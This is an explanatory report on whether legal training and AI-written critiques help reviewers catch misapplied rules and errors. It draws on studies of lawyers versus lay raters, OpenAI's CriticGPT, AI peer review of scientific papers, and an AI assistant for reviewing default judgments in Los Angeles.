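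So the lawyers could see that a literal reading produced a result they disliked, but they set that aside when asked whether the rule had been broken. In terms of the four steps, they noticed the unusual fact but, out of professional habit, declined to treat it as an exception.

Experts and lay raters may disagree about whether a rule was misapplied even when both have all the facts. In Schauer's guide dog example, a lay rater may object when the waiter turns the customer away, and a lawyer may answer that the waiter applied the rule as written. Which of them is right depends on what the institution wants reviewers to catch. If it wants to hear about every case where a rule defeats its own purpose, the lawyer has missed one. If it wants rules applied as written until someone amends them, the lay rater has raised a false alarm.

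The coordination game suggests why lawyers might lean towards the text. Two players who could not communicate earned a reward for giving the same answer, which made them follow the literal meaning more closely. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree on what its words mean. Courts also need judges to be consistent, so lawyers' textualism may come from the demands of the job as much as from any better understanding of rules.

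Having time to think also moves people towards the literal reading of a rule. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues report six studies with 2,541 participants. People's opinions of a rule, and of the accused person's character, drew them away from the literal reading. This effect was stronger under time pressure and weaker when participants had a chance to reflect. A hurried lay rater and an unhurried lawyer may therefore differ partly because of time pressure, so a study that lets them work under different conditions would overstate the effect of training if it attributed the whole difference to it.

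### Water left in the desert

Experts also differ from lay people in which facts they ignore. Kahan and colleagues asked 253 US state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two invented cases as if they were judges. In one, a law forbids depositing junk or other debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants have left 400 reusable water containers in desert on the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves.

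Kahan and colleagues varied which defendants had left the water containers because they expected this to sway people according to their values, even though it doesn't affect whether the containers are junk. They compared hierarchical individualists, who favour clear social ranks and resent collective interference, with egalitarian communitarians, who dislike rank and favour shared responsibility.

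| Share who found a violation | Aid workers | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|
| Public, hierarchical individualists | 77% | 41% |
| Public, egalitarian communitarians | 52% | 74% |
| Law students, hierarchical individualists | 63% | 36% |
| Law students, egalitarian communitarians | 43% | 32% |

Among the public, each group was harsher on the defendants whose cause it opposed. The students split the same way, but less sharply. Between 25% and 40% of the lawyers found a violation, whatever their group and whichever version they read. The judges' answers didn't follow their values either.

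The second case depended on the meaning of "knowingly". A police officer had leaked confidential information about a private citizen, and he said he didn't know a law prohibited it. The law punished officials who "knowingly violate" the prohibition, so the question was whether it covered someone who knew what he was leaking but didn't know about the ban. The public split almost evenly. In the groups that Kahan and colleagues report, between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation, whether the officer had leaked the information to a centre that supported abortion or one that opposed it.

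Kahan and colleagues attribute the lawyers' agreement to "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for the trained ability to see a dispute as an instance of a familiar type. If they are right, legal training also helps with a part of the third step that the metformin example doesn't show, which is passing over vivid facts that trigger no exception. Kahan and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, in which students' views on the death penalty affected their rulings on whether a court should admit studies of its deterrent effect, but judges' views didn't.

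But the lawyers' agreement doesn't show that they were right, because Kahan and colleagues chose ambiguous laws and neither case has a reference answer. For the leak, they cite one US Supreme Court decision in favour of each reading of "knowingly". The lawyers may have agreed because most cases of this type come out that way. That is a good reason for confidence in an ordinary case, but it is also how people come to misapply a strong rule to an exception. The samples of professionals were also modest. Each had a good chance of revealing a bias half as strong as the public's, but could have missed a much weaker one.

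The same participants also rated risks that had nothing to do with interpreting a law, such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. On those questions the judges split along the lines of their values, as the public did. Their training protected them from this only while they were doing legal work. This is the clearest result in this group of studies where professionals showed no advantage over lay people, and it is a reason not to choose reviewers for their general distinction.

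### Is the dog too large, or is the rule broken?

The wording of the question can change lay raters' answers even when no special knowledge is involved. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or text snippets, and 20 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled each item under each set of instructions.

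Some workers recorded whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that a rule was involved. The researchers counted the item as a violation if the worker ticked any feature. Other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should produce the same labels.

The factual questions produced more findings of a violation than the other method under all four codes. On average, the difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of individual meals, and for 63.3% of the meals whose features the workers disagreed about.

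Part of the difference could arise because errors add up across features. If a worker wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, an item with none of the features still has a 14% chance of being counted as a violation (1 − 0.95³). But this can't be the whole explanation, because workers also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they knew that a rule depended on them. These workers' greater knowledge of the setting doesn't fully explain the difference either, because a clear difference remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told another group of fact-finders what the judgements were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office.

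Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know a "yes" amounts to an accusation. Calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless in a description, but a tenant may lose her pet if a worker makes the same mistake when judging whether she broke a rule. A worker who considers that consequence will want to be surer before saying yes.

That makes it hard to say which set of labels is right. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as the target, since an automated system is supposed to reproduce the decisions that people would make. By that standard, the factual method raises false alarms, and models trained on factual labels also raised more of them. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as deleting at least half of the training data. A hospital might prefer the factual method because it flags more cases. If missing a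 contraindication could give a patient lactic acidosis, a form with the question "Is the eGFR below 30?" has an advantage over one with "Has the doctor made a mistake?", because the nurse who fills it in isn't accusing anyone.

An eGFR is a number, so raters have less room to be lenient about it than about the size of a dog. The effect should be stronger for exceptions that depend on judgement, such as whether a patient is dehydrated. Balagopalan and colleagues tested only crowd workers, and deliberately chose features that need no specialist knowledge. Experts might show a smaller gap because they have firmer ideas of where the threshold is, or a larger one because they are judging colleagues.

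### Which steps training improves

Training supplies knowledge of rules and exceptions, but not all of it. *Neural architecture of social punishment*, a psychology study, checked participants' legal background with five multiple-choice questions on topics such as the difference between case law and statutes. People with a law background got 74.7% right, compared with 50.4% for people without one, so even the trained group missed about a quarter of these fairly basic questions.

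This kind of knowledge is also the easiest to pass on. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, 200 people read an explanation of duress of circumstances, a criminal defence for people who break the law to escape a danger. Only 7% had any legal training or experience, and none of it was extensive. The participants then picked out the issues that would decide the case. One tempting but wrong option was whether the accused's life was at risk. The defence requires such a risk, but the prosecution had already conceded that there was one. More than nine in ten participants avoided this option, while 1% chose it alone and 8% chose it together with others.

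No lawyers took that test, so it doesn't show that the lay readers matched experts. It does suggest that once someone has selected the relevant law and set out the facts, untrained people can often apply one to the other. The GPQA outsiders could search the whole web, but nobody told them which parts mattered. That is closer to the position of a lay rater with a care plan and a search engine.

The expert advantage that is hardest to replace therefore seems to lie in the third step, recognising which fact in the case needs a second look. It also seems to lie partly in the second step, because many exceptions never occur to people who haven't met them before. This is an inference from several experiments, none of which recorded the step at which each participant failed or gave experts and lay raters the same set of misapplied rules to find. It also assumes that experts' experience still matches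 the rules, which may not be true after a rule has changed.

Training has a less certain effect on the fourth step. The lawyers in the PNAS survey were more willing than lay people to set aside their moral reservations, which would lead them to report fewer unwritten exceptions. The physicians who knew that a reply came from an AI were more likely to mark it down. Both groups had professional habits about when to object, and whether those habits help depends on the kinds of error they are reviewing.

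A careful ward clerk could probably catch the error in the care plan about as reliably as a pharmacist if given the laboratory sheet and a card with the eGFR limit for metformin. But a clerk who was given only the plan would have little reason to open the laboratory sheet.

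## Do AI-written critiques help reviewers of code and research find more errors?

A critique could give the clerk that reason. With a note beside the metformin line such as "latest eGFR 26, label limit 30", the clerk would know which page to open and what to look for. In experiments on summaries and computer code, reviewers who saw AI-written critiques reported more real faults than reviewers who worked alone, but they also had to deal with faults the AI had invented. The evidence on research papers is less direct, because the most detailed studies compare human reviews with AI reviews instead of giving the AI's critiques to human reviewers.

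Critique-assisted review usually has four stages:

1. An AI model reads the work, along with the question it answers or the source it draws on.
2. The model lists possible faults, often quoting the passage that each one concerns.
3. The reviewer checks each item, then keeps, edits or rejects it.
4. The reviewer adds any faults missing from the list and gives a verdict.

The method depends on claimed faults being easier to check than to find. Anyone with the label and the laboratory sheet can confirm the note about the metformin error in a minute or two, but checking a claim about a subtle bug may mean tracing the program almost from the start.

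### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested AI-written critiques at OpenAI on summaries of stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They trained a GPT-3-style language model to imitate critiques that people had written. One story was about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game, because the king is a character in Minecraft.

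In the main experiment, paid labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked unaided, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each one to be, and could adopt any of them. The labellers who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for the unaided labellers.

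People who accept whatever critiques they are shown could produce the same increase without finding any more real flaws. To rule this out, Saunders and colleagues asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and to record the flaw. Those labellers then judged the critiques other labellers submitted.

| Misleading summaries | Unaided | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
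| Labeller found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row is the best evidence that the critiques helped. Each of its figures has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Precision hardly changed, but labellers who had help submitted more critiques and therefore more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. They also still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

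Most of the model's critiques were about omissions, which may be particularly hard for reviewers to catch alone. But some of the gain may come from the model having processed more of the text. Saunders and colleagues used long passages and told labellers to read only as much as they needed, so an unaided labeller may have skipped the part that revealed the flaw.

### How contractors trained CriticGPT

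The 2022 model is long obsolete, but other OpenAI researchers developed the method further. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiques code written by ChatGPT, mostly in Python.

They wanted to train it on people's judgements of which critiques were better, but those judgements are unreliable when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. A rater may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is true, or notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Their answer was to plant bugs, in a procedure they call tampering:

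1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, which keeps out bugs that are too easy.
4. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rates whether each critique names the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or includes trivial or invented ones, and then ranks them overall.

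McAleese and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the contractors' overall rankings. They then adjusted CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

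One of the published examples involves a misapplied rule. A user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This works for most files, but it also accepts files in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir-old", because their paths start with the same characters. CriticGPT flagged the check as insecure because someone could exploit a similarly named directory, or a link that leads elsewhere. It also flagged problems in other lines, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated how serious those were.

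### More bugs found and more invented

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to name any particular bug, and the more likely it is to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues control this with a search procedure. They force the critic to begin each comment by quoting a piece of the code. The critic writes four versions of its first comment, and the reward model keeps the best two. The critic then continues each of those in four ways, and the process repeats until there are 28 candidate critiques. The program chooses the candidate with the highest total:

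total = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

The program adds λ to a critique's reward score for each comment, so a higher λ favours longer critiques. In a made-up example, a critique with two comments has a reward score of 3.0 and one with five comments has a score of 2.0. If λ is 0.2, the short critique scores higher, at 3.4 to 3.0. If λ is 0.5, the long one does, at 4.5 to 4.0. Raising λ therefore leads the program to report more real bugs and more invented ones. At the settings McAleese and colleagues used, CriticGPT's critiques averaged between two and five comments, and they don't claim to know which setting is best.

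OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group it used to train ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code. Some reviewed unaided, and some started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. Other contractors rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

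CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than unaided contractors did, and raters preferred the AI critiques more than 80% of the time. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time, and preferred critiques by contractors using CriticGPT to those by contractors working alone 60% of the time. An earlier rater had already noticed these naturally occurring errors, so the test left out any that people usually miss.

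A preference also isn't a count of bugs, because raters took style and general usefulness into account. The separate ratings for missed and invented problems are more informative. On the naturally occurring errors, they put the three kinds of reviewer in this order:

| | Coverage of serious bugs | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
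| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors clearly did better with CriticGPT than without it. With it, they found no more bugs than AI alone, but they removed some of the bugs it had invented. This fits how they used the form, where they often kept or deleted existing comments but less often added their own.

The contractors were also not always experts in the code they reviewed. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' low detection rate mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people could outperform CriticGPT. Someone who uses the library every day might add missed bugs to CriticGPT's list instead of only removing items from it.

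In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy, because that version couldn't find the bugs in these solutions.

CriticGPT also found faults outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. In about three-quarters of those cases, the critique did not reveal a problem that serious.

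### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, but real bugs often depend on how a change interacts with other files. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can search a whole project and run its code. In their tests, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities. So the trade-off between catching issues and avoiding false alarms isn't fixed, because a critic with better evidence can improve on both.

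They also decided that precision mattered more than the detection rate, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI now runs the reviewer on every proposed change to its own code. When it comments, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases.

That figure is only a rough guide to precision, because an author may make a change just to satisfy the tool, or put off fixing a real bug. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer changes now need bug fixes later, but they give no numbers and had no comparison group, and OpenAI sells the product. They warn that teams may treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety, an over-reliance that would be worse if the tool missed many bugs.

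### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

Error-finding is harder to measure in research papers than in code with planted bugs, because nobody knows how many faults a real paper contains. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoided this problem by judging the criticisms that reviewers made. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences, and split the published reviews into individual criticisms. They then had three leading models of late 2025 review the same version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen. The AI reviewers could read supplementary files, inspect code and search the web, but could make at most five criticisms per paper.

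Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating the 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

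| | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong in a larger share of their criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than that reviewer, and the other two models did not differ significantly from them.

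The limit of five criticisms may well have helped the AI reviewers on these measures, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. A reviewer who can make only five points will probably leave out the weakest. The human reviewers averaged almost nine points each, and journals expect them to mention small problems too. The AI reviewers also had instructions to support each claim with quotations, which would help their evidence scores.

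The study therefore measures something close to precision, and it can't show what share of a paper's faults anyone caught. The overlap between reviewers gives some indirect evidence of that share. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human reviewer did (26%). All three AI reviewers together covered 46%. If the models had missed points independently, the three should have covered about 61% (1 − 0.73³). They may have fallen short partly because some points are hard for any reviewer to spot, but the models also repeated one another. Two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two criticisms from different human reviewers.

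About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, although fewer of them were highly significant. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore looks worthwhile, but a second and third would contribute less.

The scientists' most frequent complaint about the AI reviewers, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that the AI ignored the norms of the field. For example, GPT-5.2 misapplied a rule that is sensible in much of science when it criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A specialist explained that collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep this material internally and that authors aren't expected to publish it.

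Another 37 comments were about criticisms that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction and gives its equation. A careful reader could refute this criticism by reading the methods section, whereas refuting the one about particle physics takes knowledge of the field.

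The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading source code. In a physics paper, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation, the written algorithm and the code left it unclear which version of a formula the researchers had used. The scientist who assessed this point said they don't regularly look at code because it takes too long.

Newer models have not closed the gap with human reviewers. Kim and colleagues built an automated test from the same material, scored by an AI judge. Limited to five criticisms, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made, although the judge approved 94% of the model's criticisms. With a limit of fifteen, in the team's own reviewing tool, it covered 42% with no loss of precision. This is encouraging because CriticGPT had invented more problems as its lists grew longer, but the result would be more convincing if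 scientists had done the scoring.

### Bugs that run without an error message

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between human and AI reviewers across 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. Students had fitted models that infer a hidden process from incomplete data, such as the spread of an infection from reported cases. About five fellow students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked and combined their points. Four versions of an AI reviewer, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the same reports and ran the code.

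On average, each version of the AI reviewer raised only 32% to 36% of the problems in the human reviews. Most of the points the AI reviewers made were not in the human reviews.

The AI reviewers were good at finding code that ran normally but calculated the wrong thing. In one epidemic model, the code used the number of people currently infected instead of the number of new cases in each reporting period. All four versions of the AI reviewer found this error. The students noticed only a symptom and suggested that part of the model might be "a misfit".

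Some of these errors were misapplied rules. AI reviewers caught the mistake of entering 365 observations as the yearly cycle for daily share prices. That number is right for most daily data, but stock markets open on only about 252 days a year. Human reviewers caught a different error, in which students used closing share prices without adjusting for stock splits. In both cases the code ran and the number looked ordinary, so the reviewer had to know a fact about markets to spot the error.

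All four versions of the AI missed 271 of the problems that human reviewers raised. More than half concerned the report's argument or the interpretation of its results. For instance, an analysis may fail to determine a parameter because the search for the best value went wrong or because the data contain too little information about it. Human reviewers recognised the second possibility, but the AI reviewers did not. The other missed problems concerned presentation, ways to improve the model, and knowledge of the subject.

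These results don't show how many of the AI's additional points were correct, because Lee and colleagues verified only selected examples in detail. In one, the AI reviewers correctly said that some students had mislabelled an approximate method as an exact one, but overestimated how much it mattered. In another, one version of the AI found a real bug but proposed an incorrect fix. An AI also decided which human and AI points matched. When the researchers checked a sample of these matches, they found 75% clearly correct and 7% incorrect, with the rest open to dispute.

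Three of the four versions had written guidance on what to look for, and it changed what they found. In the first semester's 16 projects, a version with guidance from the course flagged a missing comparison with simpler models about 13 times, while the version without guidance never flagged it. But only the unguided version caught that one group had changed its model's code without rebuilding the model, so the results for the "new" model almost certainly came from the old one. The guidance did not detectably change how much the AI reviews overlapped with the human ones. A checklist seems to direct an AI reviewer towards the faults it lists and may draw attention away from others.

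Students are a weaker comparison group than the reviewers of *Nature* papers, and course projects probably contain more mistakes than published research. Both studies still found that AI reviewers are strong on code and statistics and weaker where a judgement depends on context. In *Exploring AI's growing role in scientific peer review*, a 2026 Stanford University interview, computer scientist James Zou similarly considers AI strongest on inconsistencies that anyone can check, such as a number in a table that differs from the text, and weaker on the novelty or significance of research.

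### Feedback on 20,000 conference reviews

Zou also helped to run the largest experiment on AI help for reviewers, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* It took place at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference that received about 45,000 reviews of some 11,500 papers. The researchers chose half of the reviews at random. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send private comments on it, which the reviewer could ignore.

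The AI commented on the review, not on the paper. It looked for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks, and questions that the paper already answered. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper appeared to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer corrected the false alarm by asking about Llama 3 instead.

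Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received AI comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some reviews selected for feedback received no comments, mostly because the AI classified them as needing none. Even if reviewers revised none of these, the revision rate for the whole selected group would be 22%, so the AI feedback prompted revisions.

It is less clear whether the revisions helped anyone find errors in papers. Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare 100 original reviews with their revised versions in a blind test. The two preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Clearer criticisms may help authors fix faults, but the experiment didn't count faults. The AI also seldom pointed out misunderstandings of a paper, because Thakkar and colleagues had set it to do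 so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage.

In a smaller 2024 study by Livaudais and Iourovitski, *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, 73 people rated reviews of manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. Reviews by people alone averaged 3.3 out of 5, reviews by GPT-4 alone averaged 3.1, and reviews by people with GPT-4 averaged 3.9. These are ratings of overall quality, so a well-written review with an invented fault could still score highly. The researchers were developing one of the other AI tools in the study.

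### The cost of an invented fault

An invented fault costs time because the reviewer has to check it before rejecting it. Trębacz and colleagues express this as a formula for whether a comment is worth making:

value = P(real) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(invented) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves two hours of later work, and a false alarm wastes five minutes on top of the time spent checking it. If checking takes ten minutes, a comment is worth making when it has more than a 12% chance of being real. If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to 52%.

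Checking an AI comment on code can take an hour. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that she has several times dismissed an AI comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that it was right. She adds that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired for its tests struggled to judge comments on code they hadn't written.

The formula also assumes that checking gives the right answer. A reviewer who can't tell real faults from invented ones gets much less out of the same list. In a hypothetical example, an AI lists ten faults, of which six are real:

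| Reviewer | Real faults kept | Invented faults kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of real faults and 10% of invented ones | 5.4 | 0.4 | 93% |
| Accepts 70% of both | 4.2 | 2.8 | 60% |
| Accepts everything | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The reviewer in the second row may still report more real faults than she would have found alone. But her precision is no better than the AI's, and she has discarded nearly two real faults, so the AI would have done better without her. She also passes almost three invented faults to the author, who has to check them.

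Experts also sometimes misjudge whether a criticism is correct. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. The scientists judged about the same share of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be incorrect. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of the planted bug.

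The metformin plan might come back with two notes. One is that the latest eGFR is 26, below the label's limit of 30. The other is that nobody over 70 should take metformin, which is an invented rule. A pharmacist would act on the first note and dismiss the second at once. The ward clerk can confirm the first from the laboratory sheet and the label, but to reject the second she would have to read the whole label and be sure she hadn't missed anything.

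## Does AI assistance help reviewers check legal requirements?

Courts, like prescribers, check cases against fixed lists of requirements. In a study of this kind of work, law students were faster and more accurate when an AI assistant told them whether each requirement was met. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The students also caught more real defects, but most of that increase came from one of the seven requirements.

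### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling for the party that brought a case, made because the other party didn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied these rulings at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where only 6% of people sued over debts respond. With nobody on the other side to point out errors, court staff have to find them. They receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each. The files in the study averaged 55 pages.

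All of the cases came from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. If the defendant does not respond, a debt buyer normally wins, provided the claim meets certain conditions. In an invented example, a company sues in March 2024 and states that the debtor last paid in June 2020, within the four-year time limit. But the account statement on page 40 shows that the last payment was in June 2019, so the claim is too late. The reviewer needs the statement to see this, just as a reviewer of the metformin plan needs the laboratory sheet.

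With the court's judges and attorneys, the researchers defined seven requirements:

| Requirement | What the reviewer has to confirm |
|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | The complaint gives the date of the last payment, sworn evidence supports it, and the company sued within four years |
| Debtor's address | The complaint gives the debtor's name and last known address, and sworn evidence supports the address |
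| Matching claims | The request for judgment doesn't exceed what the complaint asked for |
| Charge-off balance | The complaint gives the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and sworn evidence supports it |
| Chain of title | The complaint names every later buyer of the debt, with addresses, and sworn evidence supports the chain |
| Agreement to the debt | The complaint includes a contract or a statement that shows the debtor used or paid the account |
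| Sworn declaration | Someone with personal knowledge of the records signed a declaration under penalty of perjury |

Law students trained by a lawyer then audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three students checked each case independently, and the majority view became the reference answer. In 4% of the cases, they found defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as an expired time limit. In 10%, the company had requested more money than its complaint claimed, so the judgment should have been reduced. In 32%, the company should have had to amend its papers before getting a judgment.

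The court's own record looks even worse, since it granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six that it should have refused. But this is an imperfect measure of expert performance, because court staff have about four minutes per case and no standard checklist, while the auditors had detailed written guidelines and took 14 minutes on average. The auditors also applied the requirements as they stood in September 2025 to cases filed in 2023 and 2024, and some of the court's practices may have changed in between. Staff may also have noticed some minor defects and let them pass. The audit shows that faulty judgments get through, but it can't separate the effects of limited skill from those of limited time.

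### Quotations first, recommendation second

The assistant processes each case in five steps:

1. It converts the files, including scanned pages, into text and stores them page by page.
2. For each part of a requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables needed to judge that part.
4. The program looks for each passage in the original files, discards any it can't find, and restores the exact wording of the rest.
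5. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and adds a short explanation that cites those passages.

A requirement fails if any part of it fails. The reviewer can open the original page, where the program highlights the cited passage if it can. The reviewer then makes the decision.

This order prevents the assistant from citing a passage that doesn't exist, but the assistant can still cite the wrong passage. If the second step misses page 40 in the example above, the assistant may quote the complaint accurately and recommend "satisfied". Worledge and colleagues found that the assistant rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to develop it.

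They included quotations partly because earlier research suggests that giving people evidence they can check reduces over-reliance. Their trial didn't test this, because nobody saw the recommendations without the quotations. They cite an experiment by Nielsen and co-authors in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

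### What changed for the law students

The trial involved 66 law students, who knew more law than lay raters but weren't practising experts and were new to this task. After 80 minutes of training, they worked either alone or with the assistant, assigned at random. Each student had 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups worked through the same list of requirements on screen, and any requirement they hadn't reached when time ran out counted as satisfied.

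The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. It also cut the time per requirement by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds, which saved about a minute and a half per case. The analysis covers 204 reviews from each group. Together, these are about half the 792 reviews that 66 people with 12 cases each would produce, and Worledge and colleagues don't explain the difference.

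They report detection rates and precision for each requirement. The counts below are calculated from those rates, and together they reproduce the 5.3-point gain.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught unaided | Caught with AI | False alarms unaided | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Matching claims | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
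| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

With AI help, the detection rate across all seven requirements rose from 75% to 84%, and the false alarm rate fell from about 11% to 6%. The students with AI help made 76 fewer mistakes, including 68 fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 32% to 49%, so about half of their flags were still wrong.

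As with the care plans, accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. A reviewer who approved every requirement without opening a file would make 89 mistakes, while the assisted students made 91. A missed defect may mean that a defendant who never responded loses wages over a debt the company could no longer legally collect. A false alarm mostly takes up the court's and the company's time.

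The students' errors fell by 62% for the charge-off balance, 48% for the debtor's address and 47% for the last payment and time limit, all statistically significant reductions. Reviewers have to search many pages for a particular fact to check these requirements, which may explain why most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A student who can't find the supporting page in time may conclude that it isn't there, and the assistant's quotation shows where it is.

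Students caught defects in the debtor's address in 13 reviews (68%) without the assistant and 12 (63%) with it. A difference of one review doesn't show that the assistant made students miss defects.

Matching claims followed the opposite pattern. The detection rate rose from 61% to 94%, but false alarms also rose, so accuracy hardly changed. Worledge and colleagues caution that the change in detection reflects only one or two cases, although their rates imply six more catches. No other increase in detection was large enough to suggest a real effect. Catching more of these defects could still clearly benefit the court, because they inflate what the defendant has to pay.

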